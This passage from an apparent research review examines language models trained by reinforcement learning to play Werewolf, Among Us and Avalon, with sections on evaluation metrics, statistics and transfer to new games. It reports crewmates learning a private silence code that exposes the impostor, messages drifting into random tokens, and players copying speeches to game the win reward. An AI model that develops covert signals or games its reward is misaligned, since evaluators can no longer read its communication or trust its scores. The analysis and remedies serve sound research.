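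Jiang and colleagues report the Werewolves' rise from about 55% to 72% but give no comparable figure for the Villagers, so it is unclear whether training improved both sides. They also report that 59% of surviving Werewolves hid their identity effectively, compared with 35% of those eliminated, and that 51% of surviving Villagers recognized deception, compared with 34% of those eliminated. These figures compare players within games, not the model before and after training. They suggest that the behaviors are associated with survival, but surviving players also have more turns in which to show them.

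### Crewmates who say nothing

The clearest case of a private signal comes from the Among Us experiments. When Sarkar and colleagues trained all the crewmates at the same time, the crewmates sometimes learned to send a blank line on their turns to speak. Only the impostor spoke, and everyone voted for the speaker. In other runs, the crewmates stayed in the starting room, where they would either witness the murder or see who left, and they voted for whoever moved.

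These crewmates won almost every game in the first round of self-play, before the impostor could adapt. The win rate alone would look like success, so the warning sign is a near-perfect win rate together with empty discussions or players who never move.

This happens because all the crewmates share the same policy and change together. Once silence becomes slightly more common among crewmates, speaking becomes evidence of guilt, which makes silence more rewarding still. Silence is then a version of the password that Carminati and colleagues describe, which lets the majority expose anyone who doesn't know it.

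Training a new impostor would defeat this code, because the impostor could learn to stay silent too. But the crewmates could then settle on another code, such as starting every message with the same word, and win until the impostor learned that one.

The remedy was to freeze one crewmate throughout training, using the listening-only policy, which had learned to identify the impostor but not to play well. A frozen player can't learn a new code. If three crewmates and the impostor survive the first murder and the frozen crewmate keeps talking, there are two speakers, and silence no longer reveals which of them is the impostor. The frozen crewmate also votes on its own suspicions, regardless of the code. To win reliably, the crewmates being trained have to send messages it can use, and they have to learn from what it says.

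The protection is incomplete. If the impostor chooses its first victim at random, it kills the frozen crewmate before the first discussion in a quarter of games, and the code would work again in those games. But the code would be unreliable in the other three quarters, which makes it much less useful.

Freezing a teammate also has drawbacks. The listening-only policy hasn't learned which actions are useful or how to discuss what it has seen, so one crewmate in four stays weak, and the win rates of 51% to 56% come from a team with that weakness. The other crewmates may adapt to this partner's quirks, such as a tendency to suspect whoever is named. A varied group of frozen teammates would reduce this dependence, but researchers would have to train and run more models.

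A frozen player blocks useful conventions along with bad ones. For example, crewmates could reasonably agree to report their last location before accusing anyone, as a group of people could after discussing it. But a frozen teammate might never follow this rule, which would make it less useful to the others.

Freezing players is less of a drawback for He and colleagues, because their frozen teammates have already learned from winning games. However, their evaluation puts copies of the trained policy in every seat on a team, so any private code that whole-team training had produced would have worked in the test too.

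The same doubt applies to the Werewolf win rate of nearly 100% in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, because those runs also trained every seat on one side together. The players' score for reading others correctly rose from about 0.05 to 0.70 over the same period, which shows that they were identifying roles better. But a player who recognizes teammates by a code would also score well. Games with unfamiliar teammates would help separate the two explanations.

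### Messages that stop being ordinary language

Players' messages can also lose their meaning during training. In the Among Us experiments, when the KL penalty was too weak, every model trained by reinforcement learning began to write random tokens after a few rounds and stopped improving. A player can win or change a listener's beliefs without using correct English, so only the penalty and the listeners' existing knowledge of English keep its messages in English. Listeners can lose that knowledge as training changes them too.

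The remedy is a stronger penalty for departing from the original model. Suppose a player writes 20 tokens that are each ten times as likely under the trained policy as under the original model. The log-ratio is about 2.3 per token and 46 for the message. At Sarkar and colleagues' weight of 0.05, the penalty is about 2.3, which is more than the reward of 1 for winning. At a weight of 0.005, it would be only 0.23, so a strange message that helped to win the game could still increase the player's total reward. The weight needs careful tuning, because a very strong penalty would also discourage useful changes.

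Jiang and colleagues used GPT-5 as a filter to check whether each turn sounded natural, contained at least some reasoning and followed the right format. They stopped training when many turns failed the filter or when the trained model's choice of tokens became steadily more random. The filter can catch problems that a KL penalty misses, but it makes training depend on another model's judgment.

Training can also make action tokens appear in speech. In the text version of Among Us, a player moves or votes by writing a single token. Reinforcement learning makes useful action tokens more likely, and some of that increase carries over into discussions, where a message might contain the token for "go north". The researchers addressed this with the world-modelling loss, which helps preserve the model's ordinary language.

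Another approach is to separate speech from actions in the output format. He and colleagues have the policy write each turn in JSON, a standard format with labelled fields. This makes it harder to confuse an action with a message, but formatting errors can now make a player lose, because a player does nothing on a turn the software can't read.

### Copied speeches and stock phrases

Some failures leave the language fluent. In the main run of He and colleagues, players increasingly repeated each other. To measure this, the researchers compared the set of words in each speech with those in earlier speeches from the same game:

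overlap = number of words in both speeches / number of different words in the two speeches combined

A speech counted as a near-copy if this overlap reached 60% and both speeches had at least six words. For example, two speeches of ten distinct words each would qualify if they shared eight words (8/12, or 67%) but not if they shared seven (7/13, or 54%).

They measured stock phrases by comparing speeches from different deals of the same game. After replacing every name with the same marker, they counted a speech as reused if its words overlapped by at least 80% with another speech for the same side.

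| Measure | After imitation | 120 updates | 180 updates | 240 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copies | 19% | 52% | 43% | 24% |
| Reused templates, training games | 9% | 8–11% | 8–11% | 18% |
| Believability, out of 10 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 6.5 |

In one game of Werewolves, the Seer, Michelle, said it seemed suspicious that two players were pushing the group to target Shirley. The other three villagers repeated Michelle's words almost exactly, including Shirley, who spoke about herself as if she were someone else. All four then voted for one of the accused players, who was a Werewolf, and the villagers won.

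This example shows why a reward for winning can encourage copying. Repeating the Seer is an easy way to show agreement and concentrate the votes, and GRPO gives the copied speeches the same credit as the original. Hidden players had a different reason to copy, since it helps them blend in. The share of their speeches that copied an opponent rose from 2% to 45% by update 120, then fell to 3%.

Training probably strengthened an existing tendency to copy. The untrained Qwen3-4B already produced 19% near-copies, and Sarkar and colleagues noticed that even untrained impostors sometimes imitated the crewmates who had spoken before them. Language models tend to continue patterns in their input, and a discussion contains many sentences they can imitate.

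Copying works only while the group copies the right player. If a Werewolf speaks first and falsely claims to be the Seer, villagers who repeat what it says will unite against an innocent player. In a held-out game, the hidden player repeated a citizen's mistaken accusation almost word for word, and the group voted out the accused player, who was innocent.

He and colleagues did not test a remedy. Copying declined later in the main run, but by 240 updates the policy had become worse at held-out games. At the end of the ten lighter runs, between 45% and 59% of speeches were still near-copies. Those runs played half as many games per update, so their 240 updates cover about 34,600 games, the number the main run had played when copying peaked. They are therefore too short to show whether copying usually fades with further training.

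A penalty for word overlap would be easy to add, since the software can calculate it without a judge. It would have to be mild, because players who honestly agree about a suspect will use many of the same words.

Stock phrases, by contrast, stayed near their starting level until update 180 and then doubled, with lines such as "I'm leaning toward [name]" recurring across deals. A sentence that fits any deal can appear in many wins and get credit for all of them, whether or not it helped. Reading a single game would not reveal the problem, because the sentence may make sense there. The win rate on the training games doesn't reveal it either, since it kept rising over the same 60 updates. The remedy is to compare speeches across deals during training and to stop at the checkpoint that does best on games outside the training set.

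## Measuring whether accusations become more accurate

Silent crewmates and copied speeches show that a side can win more often without getting better at finding its opponents, so researchers measure the accuracy of accusations directly. They use several measures that are easy to confuse, and guessing gives a different score on each.

### Five measures and their chance levels

- Belief is the probability a player gives to the true impostor when polled. A crewmate might give Green, the impostor, 0.4 and two other players 0.3 each.
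- Vote accuracy is the share of majority-side votes that fall on a hidden player. The same crewmate votes for Green, so a correct vote can rest on a weak belief.
- F1 compares a player's list of suspects with the true list of Werewolves.
- The share of Werewolves voted out describes what the group achieved, whatever its members privately believed.
- The win rate also depends on night kills, special roles and, in Among Us, completed tasks.

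The formula for F1 is

F1 = 2 × (Werewolves correctly named) / (players named + actual Werewolves)

If there are two Werewolves, naming one of them and one innocent player gives an F1 of 2 × 1 / (2 + 2) = 0.5. A Villager with four other living players, two of them Werewolves, also averages 0.5 by naming two at random. Naming all four scores 2 × 2 / (4 + 2) = 0.67, so a player can raise its F1 just by accusing more people.

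*SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap) defines chance as a vote spread evenly over the players a voter is allowed to choose. The smallest models tested were not reliably better than chance in most hidden-role games. The chance level must be calculated separately for each game, and it changes as players leave. In the paper's three training games, a majority-side player who guesses at random in the first vote is right 50% of the time in Werewolves (two correct choices among four other players, after one death), 40% in Undercover (two among five) and 25% in Insider (one among four).

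The list of possible answers also affects the probability assigned to the impostor. After the first death in five-player Among Us, a crewmate can vote for any of four living players or abstain. Spreading probability evenly over those five answers gives the impostor 0.20. A crewmate can raise this to 0.33 without any evidence by ruling out itself and abstaining, which is never the correct answer.

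### A small game worked through

Suppose two Werewolves face four Villagers with no special roles, and the Werewolves kill someone every night, starting with the first. Three Villagers and two Werewolves are left for the first vote. As in the earlier seven-player example, a single wrong ejection loses the game, so the Villagers must be right at this vote and again when two of them face the last Werewolf. If the group ejects someone at random, they win

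2/5 × 1/3 = 2/15

of games, or about 13%. A group that is right 80% of the time at each vote wins 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%.

*A mathematical model of the Mafia game* (Migdał, 2010) derives such figures from a recursion like Yao's and proposes random elimination as a baseline. Any departure from this baseline in real games then shows that players are using each other's behavior. But the baseline depends on the rules. With one more Villager at the first vote, the Villagers' chance of winning was one in twelve under the rule that Werewolves win once they equal the others in number. In Migdał's version, the game continues until one side is gone and players settle tied votes at random, which raises that chance to three in eight.

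The 64% also assumes that the group agrees on whom to eject. Suppose instead that each Villager votes independently and picks a Werewolf 80% of the time, choosing each equally often. The two Werewolves vote together against a Villager, and a tie ejects nobody. At the first vote, all three Villagers must pick the same Werewolf, which happens in 2 × 0.4³ = 13% of games. At the second vote, both remaining Villagers must pick the remaining Werewolf, which happens 64% of the time. The Villagers therefore win 8% of games, fewer than a group would win by agreeing to eject someone at random.

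| Measure | Random choice | Right 80% of the time, voting as one | Right 80% of the time, voting independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote accuracy | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Share of Werewolves voted out | 27% | 72% | 10% |
| Games won | 13% | 64% | 8% |

In the first column, the vote accuracy is for a single Villager guessing among the other players, and the other two figures are for a group that ejects a random player.

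Win rates can be a reasonable guide to how well majority-side players identify their opponents. In *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, Mirakhor (2026) ran more than 8,700 games of Among Us with 21 language models and asked the players for their beliefs at fixed points in each meeting. When different models played each other, crewmates' win-based ratings correlated strongly with their skill at detecting the impostor (*r* = 0.81). Impostors' ratings correlated only weakly with how well they misled the others (*r* = 0.22). These correlations are across different models, so a single model's win rate could still rise during training for reasons unrelated to detection.

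### Gains in Among Us

Sarkar and colleagues trained five sizes of RWKV using only the listening loss, which raises the probability of voting for the true impostor. Training raised the accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model from 0.20, the score expected from random guessing among the five answers, to 0.62.

After training, the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, was only slightly more accurate (0.65) than the smallest, with 169 million (0.60). The available evidence, rather than the models, may limit accuracy, because a crewmate who was alone during the murder often cannot know who did it. For example, if 43% of crewmates saw enough to be certain and the rest guessed at random among the three other players, average accuracy would be 0.62.

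An untrained model wrote the messages in these training games, so the gain is weak evidence that the trained model understands arguments. Sarkar and colleagues report win rates for their full method but no comparable accuracy figures, so it is unclear how much the later discussion training improved accuracy.

### Gains in reading transcripts

*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* tests inference separately from play. The model reads the transcript of an unfinished game and predicts each player's team in Avalon, or the set of Werewolves in Werewolf. The reward depends on the prediction's accuracy. The table compares scores early and late in training.

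| Model | Avalon | Werewolf |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.55 → 0.78 | 0.46 → 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.65 → 0.71 | 0.47 → 0.65 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.62 → 0.70 | 0.33 → 0.44 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.58 → 0.69 | 0.29 → 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-7B | no final result | 0.29 → 0.38 |

Accuracy improved in every completed run, but in a five-player Avalon game with three good players, a model that calls everyone good is right 60% of the time. The researchers don't state how many players the Avalon transcripts had, but if it was five, three of the four models ended only about ten percentage points above that level.

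The missing DeepSeek result involves the same problem. In early runs, getting better at spotting evil players made the model worse at recognizing good ones. The researchers switched to rewarding plain accuracy, and they describe the current Avalon curve as a placeholder until the new run finishes. The new reward may only hide the problem, because it rewards a model for calling doubtful players good. Separate scores for good and evil players would show whether that happened.

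The researchers repeated the Werewolf task in four independent runs. Between the first and last 20 updates, the reward rose by 20, 17, 36 and 15 percentage points, so the increase is reliable, though its size varies. Responses did not consistently grow longer, which makes it less likely that the model earned more reward by writing more. But the scores come from training curves, and the researchers don't mention a separate test set of transcripts.

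### Using evidence as it accumulates

Another experiment in the paper followed one Qwen2.5-7B run in each game and scored the model's beliefs at different stages, using accuracy for Avalon and F1 for Werewolf.

| Stage of the game | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Avalon, mission 1 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Avalon, mission 2 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Avalon, mission 3 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| Werewolf, day 1 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
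| Werewolf, day 2 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Werewolf, day 3 | 0.34 | 0.75 |

Early in training, the model scored lower as the game went on, even though it had more evidence. Perhaps the longer record confused it, or the hidden players' lies misled it. By the end of training, it scored much higher at the later stages than at the first. The researchers conclude that it had learned to combine evidence from several rounds.

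That is plausible, but Werewolves can also be easier to identify in later stages. Suppose a nine-player game starts with three Werewolves, and four players are alive on the third day. If the Werewolves win on reaching equal numbers, only one of them can still be alive. If the game also reveals the teams of ejected players, a Villager can list the two exposed Werewolves and guess the third from the other three survivors. This strategy gives an average F1 of 0.78, slightly above the trained model's 0.75. The researchers don't report the number of players or the rule for revealing teams in this experiment, so the trained model may have learned little more than to keep track of known Werewolves. Scoring only the players whose teams are still secret would show whether it learned more than that.

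A low starting score can also exaggerate a gain. In the six-player Werewolf runs that ended with a win rate near 100%, the score for reading roles rose from about 0.05 to 0.70. Naming a player at random would score 0.20 even if only one of the five other players were a Werewolf, so the model must at first have done something worse than guessing, perhaps leaving the list of suspects empty or writing it in a form the software couldn't read. Part of the rise probably comes from learning to fill in the list.

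### Votes in complete games

He et al. measured votes in live games against Gemma-3-27B. In the three training games, the untrained Qwen3-4B cast 41% of its majority-side votes against a hidden player. This rose to 63% after imitation, 82% after 180 updates of reinforcement learning and 91% after 240. Guessing would score about 38% if each game contributed the same number of first-round votes, so the untrained model was hardly better than chance.

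The gain is also repeatable, as all ten lighter runs ended with 76% to 82% of votes on hidden players. On the games kept out of training, the main run's figures were 38%, 47%, 64% and 65%, compared with about 29% for guessing. Accuracy on those games stopped rising after 180 updates, while accuracy on the training games continued to rise.

In Werewolves, the Seer revealed an inspection in 35% of its speeches after imitation and in 63% after 180 updates. The share of rounds in which all villagers voted for the same player rose from 35% to 64%. Both shares also rose in all ten lighter runs, ending at 60% to 100% for the Seer's disclosures and 57% to 76% for unanimous votes.

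### Better inference or better coordination

The rise in vote accuracy does not show that each villager reasons better. Suppose a Seer has survived the first night and inspected one other player at random. If that player is a Werewolf, which happens 40% of the time, the Seer votes for them. Otherwise, the Seer votes at random for someone not yet known to be innocent. This rule picks a Werewolf about 77% of the time. If the other villagers learn only to copy the Seer, their accuracy rises from 50% to roughly 77%.

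Some of He and colleagues' findings point in that direction. The share of the majority side's speeches that called for a vote against a named player rose from 8% after imitation to 32% after 180 updates, while the share citing specific evidence rose only from 14% to 19%. A language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, labelled the speeches, and about three-quarters of the few evidence labels the researchers checked were right. But vote accuracy rose in all five games with this kind of vote, four of which have no Seer, so following the Seer cannot be the whole explanation. Players in those four games could still have copied each other.

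*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* also trained a policy for the majority side in nine-player Werewolf, and the results again suggest that coordination matters. The majority side's win rate rose from about 10% to between 95% and 100%, and its influence on votes rose steadily. Its skill at inferring roles improved at first, then became less consistent even as the win rate kept rising.

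A prompting experiment in the same paper separates the two abilities without any training. The researchers told majority-side players in Werewolf to write down their beliefs about roles, to plan how to influence the others, or to do both. Qwen3-4B won 21% of games with neither instruction, 30% with the belief instruction, 12% with the influence instruction and 34% with both. Planning to influence the others without working out whom to suspect may have united the group behind the wrong player, but none of the other four models did worse with the influence instruction alone. All five models had their highest win rate with both instructions.

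In Mirakhor's Among Us games, meetings follow a staged debate. Removing the stages lowered the crewmates' ejection accuracy by 21.6 percentage points, so changing how players talk can be enough to change the outcome. Part of the gain from training could similarly come from more orderly discussions.

Researchers could separate these explanations by recording discussions from the imitation model and the trained model, stopping each one before the vote, and having both models vote privately on every transcript. If the trained model votes more accurately than the imitation model on the imitation model's discussions, it has become better at inference. If the imitation model votes more accurately on the trained model's discussions than on its own, the speakers have become more informative. Any further advantage of the trained team in live games would probably come from coordination.

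Some of the transcripts should open with a Werewolf who falsely claims to be the Seer. A player who has learned to follow the first confident speaker would do worse than chance on these, while one who checks claims against the record should not. Neither paper reports such a test. The transcript experiments come closest, but they train models to read other players' games instead of testing the policies that improved through play.

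### The blinded ratings

Besides running the transcript experiments, the researchers collected ratings of complete nine-player Werewolf games. In each game, either the untrained or the trained policy controlled the whole majority side. Raters saw all the roles, speeches, votes and players' private beliefs, but weren't told which policy had played. They scored each game from 1 to 5 on each of five qualities.

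After training, the average score rose from 1.43 to 2.52 for overall value, from 1.35 to 2.25 for reading roles, from 1.54 to 2.70 for influence and coordination, and from 1.21 to 2.38 for strategic correctness. The score for human-like play rose only from 1.64 to 2.00, which was not statistically significant. All of the trained policy's averages were below the middle of the scale.

*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* describes these as 178 ratings by invited human participants, but other passages suggest that a language model supplied some of them. The results section mentions a "scalable evaluator" that overlaps with one of the opponents, Qwen3.7-Plus, and the methods section describes a check that excludes games in which the opponent belonged to the "evaluator model family". The numbers also fit a mix of human and model ratings. The scalable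 evaluation covers 74 pairs of games, which would account for 148 ratings and leave 30 by people, though this split is only an inference.

In the methods section, the researchers state that all human participants gave informed consent, but not how many there were, how many games each one rated or how closely they agreed. Without the games against Qwen3.7-Plus, overall value still improved by 1.09 points. This makes it less likely that the improvement comes from how a model rated its own play, but it doesn't show that people would agree with the ratings. Until the researchers publish separate results for human and model raters, the ratings are weak evidence of how human readers judge the trained players.

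Raters could also see who won. The researchers told them not to give a high score just because the majority side won, but a correct accusation can look better reasoned to someone who already knows the roles. Hiding the roles and stopping each game before the vote would reduce this bias.

### How much a hundred games can show

Many comparisons in this field use 100 games per model. The standard error of a win rate *p* over *n* games is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is five percentage points for a 50% win rate over 100 games, so the 95% interval runs from about 40% to 60%. Researchers would need about 1,600 separate games per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of five points between two models with win rates near 50%.

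The simple formula works poorly near 0% or 100%, so He and colleagues use Wilson intervals, which work better there. The trained nine-player policy won 96 of 100 games against one opponent (Wilson interval 90% to 98%) and 72 of 100 against another (63% to 80%), so the second opponent was clearly harder. Its win rates against two other opponents, 94% and 90%, are too close to show which of them was harder.

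Testing models on the same deals allows a more precise comparison from the same number of games. Some deals are easy and others nearly hopeless, so if each model played different deals, one could look better just because it drew more easy ones. He et al. tested every model on the same fixed deals.

The McNemar test then uses only the deals on which two models had different results. If the models are equally good, each should win about half of those deals. Suppose one model wins 60 of 100 deals and the other wins 70. If their results differ on 20 deals, with the first model winning 5 and the second 15, the exact test gives a *p*-value of 0.04. If their results differ on 50 deals, with the first winning 20 and the second 30, it gives 0.20. The gap is ten points in both cases, but chance could more easily have produced it in the second.

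The test compares two particular trained models, but another run of the same training method can produce a different model. After 180 updates, the ten lighter runs of He and colleagues ranged from 72% to 80% on the training games. A convincing comparison of training methods therefore needs several runs of each.

The margin of error for vote accuracy also needs adjusting, because votes in the same discussion are not independent. If four villagers vote in each of 60 games and accuracy is 82%, treating the 240 votes as independent gives a margin of about five percentage points. If all four villagers always vote together, there are really only 60 observations, and the margin is about ten points. Training makes unanimous votes more common, so the usual calculation increasingly understates the margin as training goes on. Resampling whole games instead of single votes avoids this error.

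## Whether the skills carry over to new opponents, games and conversations

Most results so far come from the same games and opponents used in training. A model can do well on those by learning one opponent's habits or one game's routines. Researchers have therefore tested trained models against unfamiliar opponents and in unfamiliar games, but they have done much less to test whether the training helps in ordinary conversation.

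### New opponents

He and colleagues tested their policy against Gemma-3-27B, its training opponent, and then on the same fixed deals against Qwen3.8-27B, which was not used in training. The table gives Qwen3-4B's win rate in percent over six games, three of which it had trained on.

| Side and opponent | Untrained | After imitation | 180 updates | 240 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority side against Gemma | 26.1 | 44.4 | 61.1 | 66.4 |
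| Majority side against Qwen3.8 | 30.8 | 40.8 | 57.2 | 54.2 |
| Hidden side against Gemma | 45.8 | 51.9 | 74.4 | 63.9 |
| Hidden side against Qwen3.8 | 26.7 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 35.6 |

By update 180, reinforcement learning had raised the majority side's win rate by 16 to 17 percentage points against both Gemma and Qwen3.8. It had raised the hidden side's win rate by 22 points against Gemma but not at all against Qwen3.8. Imitation had already raised the hidden side's win rate against Qwen3.8 from 26.7% to 37.5%, so some of the hidden side's skill carries over, but not what it learned by playing against Gemma.

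One plausible reason is that majority players mainly learned to share information and vote together, which depends mostly on their own teammates. A hidden player has to mislead the other team, and a story that fools Gemma may not fool Qwen3.8. He and colleagues also suspect that the deception adapted to the training opponent, and suggest training against a more varied set of models. However, the majority players in this test were all copies of the same policy, so the test didn't measure how well that policy would work with unfamiliar teammates.

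*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* tested its nine-player Werewolf policy as the whole village against nine models, with 100 games against each. The villagers won 72% of games against Kimi-K2.5, 96% against Qwen3-4B and between 81% and 94% against the other seven. The paper says that none of these models was the "immediate training opponent", but it doesn't name that opponent, so it isn't clear which of the nine was most like it. All of them except Kimi-K2.5 and GLM-4-9B are Qwen models. If the training opponent was too, those two would be the least like it, and the villagers won 90% of their games against GLM-4-9B.

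The paper also gives no win rates for untrained villagers against these nine models. Untrained villagers won about 10% of games at the start of training, so the policy very likely improved against most of the nine, but the size of each gain is unknown. The trained villagers found Kimi-K2.5's Werewolves harder to identify, voting out 62% of them, compared with 91% of Qwen3-4B's.

*The Stackelberg Speaker* tests its trained model, the refiner, with unfamiliar teammates. The refiner rewords messages that a larger model drafts. The researchers ran 500 games each of Werewolf, Avalon and One Night Werewolf, filling every seat at random from a pool of different agents. Adding the refiner to an existing agent raised its overall win rate by two to eight percentage points. In Werewolf, for example, the LSPO agent's win rate rose from 38.6% to 44.7%. Only the agents' designs were new, because all the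 agents ran on Gemini-2.5-Flash, one of the three models that produced the refiner's training data.

The same paper reports the only tests in this group that included games against people. Sixteen volunteers each played five games of Werewolf with six agents from the pool. LSPO won 41.3% of its games without the refiner and 44.1% with it, but each kind of agent filled only about 80 seats, so a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

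### New games

He and colleagues kept the hidden-role games Spyfall, Resistance and Chameleon out of training. In Chameleon, five players see the same card of 16 words, and everyone except the Chameleon knows which word is secret. Each player gives a one-word clue, and then they discuss and vote. A Chameleon who gets caught can still win by naming the secret word.

On the held-out games, reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-4B's win rate against Gemma from 39.7% to 54.4%. The 32-billion-parameter model rose from 48.3% to 55.6%, and the smallest, with 1.7 billion, only from 32.5% to 36.7%. The smallest model had gained the most on the training games, 32 points, so a large gain there doesn't predict a large gain on new games. None of the three matched GPT-5-mini's 56.1%, although all had beaten it easily on the training games.

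The 54.4% is also the best result of the best run. The second run reached 51.4% after 60 updates, then declined to 38.1%. All ten lighter runs finished above the imitation model, which makes some real improvement likely, but they averaged 45.8%, so a typical gain seems to be about six points instead of fifteen.

Some of the habits learned in training suited the new games and others didn't. In Spyfall, majority players cited specific evidence in 21% of their speeches after 180 updates, up from 1%, and they gave away the secret location less often. In Chameleon, citizens gave the secret word itself as their clue 20% of the time, up from 5%, which reveals the word to the Chameleon. This mistake also became more common in all ten lighter runs. Sharing information openly helps villagers in Werewolves, and the policy may have carried that habit into Chameleon, where it hurts the citizens.

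He and colleagues then tested all three models against nine others on 17 competitive games from *SocialGym*, including the six hidden-role games. They summarized the results as Elo ratings, which come from chess. On the usual Elo scale, a player rated 42 points above an opponent should score about 56% against them.

| Model | Gain over all 17 games | Gain in hidden-role games |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 80 | 122 |
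| Qwen3-4B | 42 | 71 |
| Qwen3-32B | 39 | 62 |

The smallest and largest models also improved in Bargaining. None of the three models changed significantly in bluffing games, social-strategy games or normal-form games, where players choose simultaneously from a short list of moves. Half of the hidden-role games were used in training, so even the scores in the right-hand column reflect both practised and new skills.

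Models with similar overall ratings can perform differently against a particular opponent. After training, Qwen3-1.7B had almost the same Elo as GPT-4o (1056 and 1066), but it won 37% of the held-out games against Gemma, while GPT-4o won 58%.

### Overtraining and the choice of a checkpoint

Between updates 180 and 240 of the main run, Qwen3-4B's win rate kept rising on the training games, to 85.6%, but fell from 54.4% to 44.7% on the held-out games, so choosing a checkpoint by training games alone would have favored the one that did worse on held-out games.

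Two hidden roles account for the whole decline. The Resistance spies' wins fell from 52 out of 60 to 27, and the Chameleon's from 58 to 40. Together these roles won 43 fewer games, but total wins fell by only about 35, so the other roles combined did slightly better than before.

Resistance spies and Chameleons both got worse at simple decisions between updates 180 and 240. In Resistance, as in Avalon, a hidden player on a mission can make it fail. The spies did this 98% of the time at update 180 but only 60% at update 240. Caught Chameleons named the secret word 92% of the time at the earlier checkpoint and 37% at the later one. In one deal where the word was "rabbit", the later version talked about needing to eat some cheese and then guessed "moo", its own clue.

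He and colleagues conclude that researchers must use held-out games to decide which checkpoint to keep. But a game used to make that choice is no longer an independent test. Suppose five checkpoints from a run would each win 46% of held-out games in the long run. With 360 test games each, their measured win rates have a standard error of about 2.6 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the five rates will average about 49% by luck alone.

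Luck of that size can't explain all of the 54.4%, and the chosen checkpoint was probably good at these three games against Gemma. However, 110 of its 196 wins came from the Resistance spies and the Chameleon, so a different set of held-out games might have favored another checkpoint. The 54.4% is also a poor forecast for anyone repeating the training, because stopping at update 180, as in the main run, could instead give them the 38.1% of the second run, whose better checkpoint came at update 60.

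Researchers usually avoid this problem by using separate games for training, choosing the checkpoint and the final test. He and colleagues acknowledge that separate validation games would have made their results fully independent of the choice of checkpoint. With only six hidden-role games available, researchers could choose the checkpoint on two of the three held-out games and test it on the third, then repeat this with each of the three as the test game. They could also fix the number of updates in advance and report every run, which is why the 45.8% average of the ten lighter runs is a better estimate of what the method usually achieves.

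### Ordinary conversation

Sotopia, an environment for simulated social situations, gives two characters a scenario, a background and private goals that may conflict. For example, one might want to go camping while the other would rather visit a museum. After the conversation, a language model scores each character on seven scales, including goal completion and believability, both scored from 0 to 10.

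*The Stackelberg Speaker* reports small improvements on Sotopia when its refiner reworded the messages of two existing agents. The goal score rose from 8.43 to 8.58 for ReAct, a simple prompted agent, and from 8.70 to 8.92 for MetaMind, a more elaborate one. On 90 harder tasks, the gains were 0.06 and 0.43 points. The researchers trained a separate refiner for Sotopia on 3,000 examples from it, and didn't test the Werewolf refiner there. The results therefore support the paper's claim that its training framework transfers to open-ended situations, but they can't show whether anything learned in Werewolf helps in conversation.

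Jiang and colleagues also trained directly on Sotopia, using GPT-5's scores for each conversation as the reward. A related model, GPT-5-Chat, judged the final test. In 100 conversations with the untrained Qwen2.5-7B, the trained version scored moderately higher on the scales used in training. Its lead was larger on five new scales, especially willingness to compromise. In one example of compromise, a character suggests fried chicken tonight and promises a trip to a salad bar tomorrow.

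They interpret this as collaboration emerging from competing goals. The behavior could also be a good way to get a high score from the judge, which gives partial credit when a character achieves part of a goal. Because the comparison is with the untrained model, it includes the effect of the supervised fine-tuning done before reinforcement learning. Their Werewolf player is a separate model based on Qwen3-4B, and they report no Sotopia results for it.

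He and colleagues applied Sotopia's scales to hidden-role games instead of conversations. Across the three model sizes, reinforcement learning raised the goal score by 0.4 to 0.8 points and lowered believability by 0.8 to 1.6. The higher goal score may add little to the win rate, since a player's main goal is to win. The believability score is more informative, because a policy can win more often while sounding less like a sensible person.

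When He and colleagues examined why the judge had marked players down, its complaints about copied speech rose and fell with a direct count of copied words, and a second judge showed the same pattern. That makes the scores credible as a comparison between versions of one policy. But they did not reflect the policy's decline at held-out games, because average believability recovered to its starting level by update 240, just as that decline was happening.

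A judge's score is weaker evidence when the model was trained to score well with the same judge or a closely related one, because it may have learned to produce whatever that judge rates highly. In *The Stackelberg Speaker*, Gemini-2.5-Flash both judged the conversations and wrote the draft messages. The paper notes that training made messages longer, and a judge may give messages higher scores just for being longer. Neither paper reports human ratings of its Sotopia conversations.

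Bargaining over a price can be scored without a judge. In another experiment in *The Stackelberg Speaker*, a separately trained refiner helped a buyer close 46.8% of deals, up from 33.2%. The buyer's share of the available surplus rose from 39.8% to 56.5%. This is better evidence that the training can change the outcome of a conversation, though the seller was a language model and the refiner had again trained on the task itself.

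### General skill or habits of one family of games

He and colleagues argue that training on game results can "cultivate transferable social reasoning". Their results for Qwen3-4B show how much of the gain from reinforcement learning remains as the test conditions become less like those in training.

| Test after 180 updates | Win rate after imitation | After reinforcement learning | Gain in points |
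|---|---|---|---|
| Training games, training opponent | 56.7% | 81.1% | 24.4 |
| Training games, new opponent | 46.4% | 57.2% | 10.8 |
| Held-out games, training opponent | 39.7% | 54.4% | 14.7 |
| Held-out games, new opponent | 31.9% | 37.5% | 5.6 |

When both the games and the opponent are new, less than a quarter of the original gain remains, and it is barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.045). This result comes from the main run, whose checkpoint did unusually well on the held-out games, so a typical run might keep less.

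The remaining gain is hard to explain as pure memorization, because votes became more accurate on held-out games whose rules and secrets differ from those used in training. This happened in the main run and in nine of the ten lighter runs. The policy seems to have learned something about pooling clues and agreeing on a suspect. That skill is useful wherever a group has to find a hidden opponent by voting, but it isn't the same as understanding people. The lack of clear progress in most other kinds of games suggests that it doesn't transfer widely.

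He and colleagues cite related work with similar findings. Hua and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B separately on six kinds of two-person negotiation and coordination, and found that training on one kind helped most with others that had a similar structure. Sarangi and Salam (2026) trained small models on questions about what other people believe, and the improvement disappeared when the structure of the questions changed.

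To test general social skill directly, researchers could train a model only on hidden-role games and then, with no further training, have it talk with people in situations like Sotopia's. They would also need a comparison model given the same amount of training on a game without conversation, since practice at following instructions and formats could raise the scores too. He and colleagues tested their trained models in one kind of dialogue outside the games, but they measured honesty rather than social skill.

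## Lying by trained players

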